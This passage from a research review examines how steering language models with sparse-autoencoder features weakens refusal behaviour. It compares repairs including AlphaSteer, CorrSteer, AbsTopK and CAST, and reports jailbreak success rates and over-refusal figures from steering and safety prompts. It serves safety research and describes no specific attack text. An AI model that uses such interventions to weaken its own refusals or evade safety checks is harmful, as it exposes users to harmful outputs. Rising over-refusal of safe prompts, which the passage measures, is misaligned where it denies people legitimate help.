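| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct-logit footprint, for features moved (0.39) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Encoder length, for signed stability (0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct-logit footprint, for features moved (0.46) |

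Side effects were partly predictable, and these predictions were on average better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. But crowding, the most obvious measure of overlap, was the best predictor of collateral only in GPT-2, and it was almost useless in Pythia. Overlap at the steered layer evidently explains only part of what happens in later layers.

Some of the success in predicting collateral on Llama is also unsurprising, because its SAE's decoder directions differ in length and adding one copy of a longer direction changes the activations more. Length alone predicted the size of the effect on the logits with a correlation of 0.73. When Duan predicted collateral per unit of effect instead of the raw count, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.47.

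To test whether such predictions could help developers choose features, Duan ranked features that the linear model had not seen, favouring high stability and low collateral per unit of effect. Duan then steered with groups of 25 to 32 features from the top and bottom of the ranking on new Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
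|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68* | 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174* | 0.214* | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220* | 0.212* | 0.21 | 0.28 |

\* Difference between the clean and messy groups not statistically significant.

Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama, it reduced collateral by about a quarter. This result is the most relevant to current models, but it was not robust, since the main ranking no longer significantly improved either measure with an SAE four times as large. In GPT-2, the reduction in collateral was no longer significant when Duan doubled the push.

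Comparing the top-ranked features with the bottom-ranked ones also overstates the method's benefit, because a developer without a ranking would not deliberately choose the worst features. On Gemma, randomly chosen features had almost exactly the same collateral per unit of effect as the supposedly clean ones. On GPT-2, the clean group was more stable than the random one, but its lower collateral could have been due to chance.

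The steering was also very weak. On Gemma, it changed next-token probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001. The first-order estimate should work well under these conditions, but the refusal experiments used steering strong enough to change whole answers.

None of the four models had been through safety training, and Duan measured only logits and features on Wikipedia text, with no safety tests or conversations. A change in a refusal feature would count the same as a change in a punctuation feature, so a low collateral score cannot show that steering leaves refusals intact.

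### What steering changes in the text

Chalnev and colleagues looked at the effect of steering on finished text. For every feature in an SAE with 16,384 features, they steered the base version of Gemma 2 2B and generated 896 completions of 32 tokens each. They then ran the completions back through the model and compared the average feature values with those for unsteered text:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[\mathbf{z}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[\mathbf{z}] .$$

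In one selected example, a feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another feature, active on the word "say", increased the activity of a feature for "Hello". The order in which words usually occur links these features, and the angle between two decoder directions does not necessarily reflect that link.

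A search for wedding-related features in an older Gemma model suggests the same thing. The team found 16 features they judged to be related when they followed similar effects, and 7 when they followed similar decoder directions. Only five features appeared in both searches.

The measurements also contain a sign of general disturbance. The feature that increased most under both month and "say" steering was the same one, a common feature with no clear meaning. To separate such shared effects from specific ones, Chalnev and colleagues measured 50,000 steering vectors, each scaled to worsen the model's predictions by the same amount, and fitted

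$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{v}M + \mathbf{b} .$$

The matrix $M$ captures the effects of steering that depend on the direction of $\mathbf{v}$, and $\mathbf{b}$ captures those that occur regardless of direction. A few very common features dominate $\mathbf{b}$, including some that are active on the start-of-text marker. The team suspects that some features become more active simply because steering has made the text less coherent.

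Their method, SAE-targeted steering, uses both parts. For a target feature $j$, it adds a vector in the direction of

$$\frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\|M\mathbf{b}\|} ,$$

where $M_j$ is the direction that most increases feature $j$ in the fitted model. The subtraction is meant to counter the shared effect. On nine topics, the team multiplied a judge's scores for topic and coherence and took the best result over all strengths. The average was 0.36 for the new method, 0.13 for a feature's own decoder direction and 0.22 for a dense vector. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.34, 0.22 and 0.25, although the dense vector did better on four of the nine topics.

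Used alone, the subtracted term raised Gemma's coherence score from 0.64 to 0.72 before stronger steering reduced it. Random vectors produced no such rise. This could mean that steering has a shared harmful effect that is partly reversible. But the term also filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues warn that the judge may simply have rewarded those. They tested only short completions from base models, so the method's effect on refusals is unknown.

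### Effects that depend on the prompt

The gradient in the first-order estimate depends on the activation, so the same feature can have different effects in different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B with three types of SAE. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Removal always shifts the activation at that layer along the same line, so any variation in the direction of the effect must arise in later layers.

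Very few of the features that help the model recall which country a city is in had a single consistent effect direction: 5 of 7,715 in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third. Another 14 to 36 per cent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure, and most of the rest fitted no simple pattern. These counts depend on cut-offs that the team chose, but Duan's results for the same layer of the same model show a similar general pattern. The stability of 0.2 in those results means that a typical effect is nearly 80 degrees away from the average one.

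If a feature's effect on refusal changes with the prompt, steering it may weaken refusal of one request and leave another unaffected. This could explain why Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature's success in breaking refusal of one request predicted little about its success on another. The support is indirect, because Hoang and colleagues removed features that were already active, whereas steering usually adds a feature where it was absent.

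Hoang and colleagues also studied features that were active whenever the model had to use information from the prompt, for example to copy a word or apply a made-up rule. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to groups of words. Removing nine such features from one SAE cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94 per cent on average. None of the features for using the prompt were also selected for recalling countries.

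A disturbance could therefore damage a model's ability to use rules in the prompt while leaving its stored facts intact. This would fit with losses being larger on IFEval than on MMLU, but it is a conjecture because the study tested neither benchmark.

### Whether safety should fail before knowledge

Neither explanation alone predicts that steering would reduce refusals without lowering MMLU scores. General disturbance implies that every ability declines, but not which declines first. Overlap implies that steering changes many features, but an unrelated change should strengthen the refusal signal about as often as it weakens it. Both explanations need a further assumption, for example that a small disruption is enough to prevent refusals, or that MMLU is too easy to reveal a loss of knowledge.

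Rescaling activations shows how such an assumption could work. Suppose a model refuses when a signal exceeds a fixed threshold of 1, and a harmful request produces a signal of 1.1. Weakening everything by 20 per cent lowers the signal to 0.88, and the model complies. If the four options in an MMLU question have scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the same weakening gives 4, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, so the model's answer doesn't change. In this example safety fails first because refusal depends on a fixed threshold, while the exam answer depends only on which score is highest. No experiment has shown that refusal works this way.

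Safety also does not always fail first. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped Llama's refusal feature at 3, its math performance had nearly collapsed while refusals were still rising. Knowledge scores on multiple-choice questions may be unusually robust, so a fairer test would measure how the same disturbance affects refusals and a task that requires several steps. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) does this by adding random noise to the activations at every layer and testing both refusals of harmful requests and accuracy on GSM8K. It concludes that noise degrades refusals, which supports a role for disturbance. But steering uses a fixed vector at one layer rather than fresh noise at every layer, so abilities might fail in a different order.

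Subtracting the modal verbs feature's direction instead of adding it would help distinguish the two explanations, because at the same strength both disturb the activations by about the same amount. If disturbance caused the 35 harmful answers, the model should also give harmful answers to many of those requests when the direction is subtracted. If the cause was overlap with a refusal signal in a later layer, subtracting the direction should strengthen that signal, and the model should refuse nearly all of those requests again.

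## Ways to reduce the side effects

Steering may do damage mainly because it pushes activations too far, in which case steering less strongly or on fewer prompts should help. If the damage depends mainly on the direction, a better direction should help even at the same strength. Researchers have tried both approaches, and their results are also evidence about what causes the damage. The most careful repair of a harmful steering vector used dense vectors and has not yet been tried on SAE features.

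### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

A refusal clamp does much of its damage on prompts that don't need it. Conditional steering applies the clamp only when a test flags the prompt as harmful. The test is typically a threshold on how similar the prompt's activations are to those of known malicious prompts (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaSteer*).

One way to reduce side effects is to clamp a feature only on prompts that a test flags as unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues tried an early version of this, and their results for a permanent clamp allow a rough estimate of what a good test could achieve. Suppose the test flags 90 per cent of unsafe prompts and 5 per cent of safe ones, and its mistakes are random. With feature 22373 clamped at 12 on flagged prompts only, Phi-3 Mini would refuse about 92 per cent of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9 per cent of safe ones, compared with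 96 and 68 per cent under the permanent clamp. If the test also flagged 5 per cent of mathematics problems, the GSM8K score would fall from 82.5 to about 80 per cent.

However, a service with such a test hardly needs steering. If it returned a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt, it would refuse about 96 per cent of the unsafe prompts and 11 per cent of the safe ones. Steering would let the model answer about a third of the prompts that the test flagged by mistake, though many of those answers would be poor at this steering strength. The test's mistakes would also probably not be random, since an unsafe prompt disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the test.

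A developer who steers towards a harmless style could use the same test in reverse, switching steering off when a request looks harmful. If the test detected nine in ten harmful requests, Llama's average harmful compliance under SAE steering would drop from 4.6 to about 0.5 per cent. Both uses limit how often the damage occurs but do not change how steering affects an answer, so their success would not support one explanation over the other.

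Setting a feature to zero needs no separate check for when to intervene, because it changes only the tokens where the feature was active. This keeps side effects small, but it cannot make a model refuse when its refusal features are inactive, as they may be under a jailbreak. Zeroing is more useful for removing knowledge or behavior. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes a standard removal test in which experimenters set features for hazardous biology to a negative value, but only when those features are active. They report the best result among the settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99, presumably as a share of the original score.

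### A push that vanishes on harmless prompts

Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer to make the push depend on the activation itself. Instead of a fixed vector, they add the activation multiplied by a learned matrix $A$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \lambda A\mathbf{x} .$$

One method learns a matrix $A$ for which $A\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is a prompt's activation, is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ for harmful ones. It first collects last-token activations from many harmless prompts and finds the null space, which is the set of directions in activation space that those activations do not use. If $P$ is the projection onto these directions, $P\mathbf{x}$ is zero for every harmless prompt in the sample, and so is $A\mathbf{x}$ for any matrix $A = BP$. The method then chooses $B$ by regularised least squares so that $BP\mathbf{x}$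 is close to $\mathbf{r}$ on a sample of harmful prompts.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the second was 0 for harmless prompts and 1 for harmful ones. The matrix would multiply $\mathbf{r}$ by the second coordinate, so the method would add nothing to a harmless activation of $(5, 0)$ and all of $\mathbf{r}$ to a harmful one of $(5, 1)$. If a jailbreak lowered the second coordinate to 0.5, the method would add only half of $\mathbf{r}$. The method should therefore be weakest against jailbreaks that make the activations of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one. Yeo and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks weakened harm features much more in Gemma than in Llama, so the protection may vary between models.

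Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models refuse a wide range of jailbreaks more reliably than earlier steering methods did, while largely preserving general ability. In their plots, AlphaSteer hardly moved the activations for harmless prompts, whereas an earlier method that adds a corrected refusal vector to every prompt moved them noticeably. General ability survives because AlphaSteer barely steers ordinary prompts, so the result does not show that adding a refusal direction leaves general ability intact.

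The protection is also approximate. With more harmless prompts than dimensions, the activations usually have at least a small component in every direction, so an engineer has to treat the directions with the smallest components as unused. The method used a dense refusal vector, but the mathematics doesn't require one. An experimenter could replace $\mathbf{r}$ with the decoder direction of Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature and check whether GSM8K accuracy is preserved.

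### Choosing features by what they do

Since a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure separately which tokens activate a feature and which tokens it promotes. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's final prediction step. A feature has a high input score if the tokens that activate it most strongly are on this list. It has a high output score if amplifying it makes a listed token more probable. To measure this, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

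$$S_{\text{out}} = Q_{\text{steered}} - Q_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad Q = \left(1 - \frac{\rho}{|V|}\right)p ,$$

where $p$ and $\rho$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked listed token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores of the last third. Strong steering with an input feature that was active on the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Steering with an output feature for hair produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

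On *AxBench*, removing features with an output score below 0.1 raised Gemma 2 9B's average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered scores with the original *AxBench* scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their filtered scores were 86 and 21 per cent higher than their own unfiltered scores, so much of the reported improvement came from other differences in set-up. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features were removed. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

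Output features may cause fewer side effects, because a feature that needs only a small push to produce its effect should disturb the model less. This is only a prediction, since *AxBench* does not measure refusals. The output score checks only whether wanted tokens become more likely, so Llama's harmful modal verbs feature could score well on it. Duan's screening looks for unwanted changes in other features, but it has not been tested on refusals either.

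### Choosing features by their link with success

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, choose features by how well they go with good results. They run a model on a task, record the feature values on the tokens it generates, and correlate each feature's value $z_i$ with a score $y$ for success:

$$r_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)\operatorname{Var}(y)}} .$$

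For HarmBench, success means refusing a harmful request. In each layer, the main version of the method takes the feature most strongly correlated with success and adds its decoder direction from the last prompt token onwards. The steering strength is the feature's average value in successful answers, which keeps the added vector close to a size that the model produces naturally. A pruned version keeps only the features that improve validation results when steered alone.

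They also define a side-effect ratio,

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{number of answers that became worse}}{\text{number of answers that changed}} ,$$

where a change means that a right answer became wrong or a wrong one right. The ratio is 0 if every change was an improvement and 0.5 if improvements and losses cancel out. On MMLU, the main version corrected about 697 of Gemma 2 2B's answers and spoiled about 182, which gives a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning reached almost the same accuracy with a ratio of 0.41. The ratio reveals changes that accuracy hides, but Cho and colleagues compute it on the same task they steer for. It therefore measures how often the intended effect fails. A method could score 0 on HarmBench and still ruin the model's arithmetic.

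Steering raised Gemma's refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench from 46.6 to 73.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points over five runs. Steering with only the best feature left the rate at 46.6 per cent. Accuracy on XSTest, which counts both refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones as correct, stayed at about 87 per cent. Features chosen for MMLU raised accuracy on that test from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent. Most of this gain may come from answering in the required format, because the unsteered model scored 55.4 per cent when forced to choose one of the four letters.

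Safety steering looks worse when tested at different strengths. The table shows percentages for Gemma 2 2B from one run, with strength as a multiple of the normal setting.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.4 | 52.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 9.5 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 21.9 | 52.0 |
| 1.5 | 60.4 | 36.7 | 51.4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 49.9 |

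Cho and colleagues consider the normal setting the best compromise and write that over-refusal remains low, although it rose ninefold. Of the prompts the model still answered at half strength, it refused 13 per cent of the harmful ones and 14 per cent of the safe ones at full strength, so by this measure the increase was not selective at all.

The rise in over-refusal means about 33 more refusals among the 169 safe prompts, but only about 17 answers became worse in the main XSTest test. The two tests must have differed in their features or scoring, so the stable accuracy in the main test cannot show that the HarmBench gain came without over-refusal.

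At double the steering strength, the model collapsed and gave incoherent answers. This experiment used a classifier to identify refusals, so those answers lowered the safety score, whereas Assogba and colleagues' scoring would have counted them as safe. MMLU fell by only 2.3 points, so it would have been a poor indicator of the collapse.

The results for mathematics suggest that choosing features well does not remove the side effects. Steering with features associated with correct GSM8K answers lowered average accuracy on that same test from 54 to 40 per cent, and results varied widely between runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that different reasoning steps need different steering, but their method adds the same vector throughout. The choice of features still matters a great deal. Steering with one random feature per layer reduced MMLU accuracy to 6 per cent, or 29 per cent when the model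 had to choose a letter. However, the random steering vectors were not necessarily the same size as the chosen ones, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

### Features that can be negative

A different possibility is that the usual SAEs find poor directions to begin with. Their feature values cannot be negative, so a concept with two opposite ends, such as male and female, needs two features or loses one of its ends. Zhu and colleagues remove this restriction in AbsTopK. If $u_i$ is the encoder's reading for feature $i$, they set

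$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With AbsTopK, one feature can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The steering test compared AbsTopK with a dense vector and two standard SAEs, TopK (which keeps the $k$ largest values) and JumpReLU (which keeps values above a threshold). Each table cell gives the HarmBench safety score, then MMLU accuracy, in per cent.

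| Model and layer | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Dense vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

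Steering with AbsTopK lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 to 4.0 points for the standard SAEs, and it was slightly safer than both standard SAEs in every row. This fits the idea that part of the damage comes from the directions an SAE learns. But the improvement only brings SAE steering level with the dense vector, which was safer than AbsTopK in three of the four rows and never differed from it by more than 0.3 points on MMLU.

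The safety scores rose by 51 to 64 points, but Zhu and colleagues did not test how many safe prompts the models refused. They also left out IFEval, mathematics and a comparison with prompting, so the table cannot show whether AbsTopK avoids the over-refusal and the drop in mathematics performance that O'Brien and colleagues found.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, try to repair dense vectors that weaken safety by accident. Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (CAST), searches for a single direction to remove. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the original vector and $\hat{\mathbf{q}}$ the learned direction, the corrected vector is

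$$\mathbf{v}^* = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|}{\|\tilde{\mathbf{v}}\|}\,\tilde{\mathbf{v}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{v} - (\hat{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\hat{\mathbf{q}} .$$

The first factor restores the original length. To find $\hat{\mathbf{q}}$, they solve

$$\min_{\hat{\mathbf{q}}}\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0 .$$

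The safety loss falls as the steered model gives more probability to refusal words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of its answer to a harmful request. Training also applies two limits. The first keeps the model's predictions close to those under the original vector on prompts that call for the intended behaviour. The second allows no increase in refusal probability on safe prompts. The weight on each limit rises while the solution violates it and falls otherwise.

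They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives percentages at the standard positive strength. Attack success is measured on plain harmful requests and six jailbreaks, three of which were not used in training. The IFEval column is an average over the three behaviours.

| Model | Vector | Average attack success | Highest attack success | IFEval |
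|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 1.5 | 4.7 | 84.7 |
| | Original | 12.5 | 51.2 | 84.2 |
| | Refusal direction removed | 10.8 | 51.4 | – |
| | CAST | 2.3 | 8.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 24.5 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| | Original | 35.0 | 63.5 | 79.9 |
| | Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | – |
| | CAST | 15.7 | 29.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 9.0 | 20.6 | 86.6 |
| | Original | 26.8 | 59.5 | 84.9 |
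| | Refusal direction removed | 18.8 | 35.9 | – |
| | CAST | 7.5 | 20.3 | 84.0 |

On average, CAST also preserved 88 per cent of the intended effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it on the other two.

The corrected vectors are as long as the originals, so the direction of the originals, not just their length, must matter to why they weakened safety. Overlap with the known refusal direction explains only a small part of this, since removing that direction helped much less. CAST may do better because its training runs through the later layers and so accounts for indirect effects on refusal. Its success with a loss that covers only four tokens also supports the view that the opening of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses.

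The damage to mathematics seems to have a different cause from the damage to safety. The correction restored most of Llama's safety but none of its lost accuracy in mathematics. The original vectors lowered its GSM8K score by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. Disturbance could explain the mathematics loss, and overlap could explain the safety loss. However, CAST's training included no term to protect mathematics, which could also be why the correction didn't restore it.

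Li and Kasneci attribute the loss of safety to a separable component of the vector. The results for the Qwen models suggest that CAST does more than remove this component. Attack success fell below the rate without steering, so the corrected vectors must themselves make attacks harder. A simple push towards refusal would make attacks easier when reversed, but on Qwen 7B the corrected vectors helped whether they were added or subtracted. Against AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak that evolves readable prompts, they lowered attack success by 19 points when added and 32 when subtracted. They may interfere with the way jailbreaks work. The IFEval scores are slight evidence that the correction harms instruction-following. Subtracting the corrected self-awareness vector lowered Qwen 7B's score by 4.6 points, whereas subtracting the original raised it by 0.6.

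When Li and Kasneci removed both limits on the search for Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals on safe prompts rose by 50 points. With both limits in place, corrected vectors caused at most about 3 points more false refusals on XSTest than no steering. The correction is less reliable at high steering strength. At 1.5 times the standard strength, Llama's corrected corrigibility vector still raised one jailbreak's success rate by 12.5 points, compared with 47 for the original vector.

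A developer also needs a separate correction for each vector. Steering with an uncorrected sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points. Steering raised it by 4.7 points when the average of the directions learned for the three behaviours was removed from the vector, and lowered it by 5.5 points when the correction was trained for sycophancy. Each correction took about 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for the smaller models, so correcting 1,000 SAE features would take about 1,500 hours.

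Li and Kasneci did not apply CAST to SAE features. The modal verbs feature would be a good test because its decoder direction hardly overlaps with the known refusal direction. If CAST brought the 35 harmful answers from steering with this feature close to zero while the model kept using "might" and "could", the harm would come from a removable part of the feature's direction. If every correction that prevented the harmful answers also removed the intended effect, a developer would have to choose another feature.

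### Comparison with a safety prompt

A system prompt is far easier to try than any of these methods. With the safety prompt that O'Brien and colleagues wrote, Phi-3 Mini scored 68 per cent on MMLU and 83.5 on GSM8K, both within a point of its normal scores. The clamp at 10 lowered each score by at least 10 points, but it made the model refuse far more unsafe WildGuard prompts than the system prompt did.

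Prompting also caused over-refusal. With the safety prompt, the model refused 18 per cent of the safe prompts in WildGuard and 55 per cent of those in XSTest, compared with 41 and 36 per cent with the clamp at 10, so which method over-refuses more depends on the benchmark. The safety prompt made the model more cautious without the loss in mathematics seen with steering, which suggests that this loss comes from the way steering produces refusals rather than from caution itself.

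The evidence on how well prompting protects against long attacks is contradictory. O'Brien and colleagues report that Crescendo succeeded in 29 per cent of conversations with the safety prompt in their main comparison, slightly less than with the clamp at 12, but in 71 per cent with a safety prompt in their attention-steering tests. The difference between the two prompt results is larger than the effect of any clamp they tested, so their experiments cannot show whether steering protects better than a prompt in long conversations.
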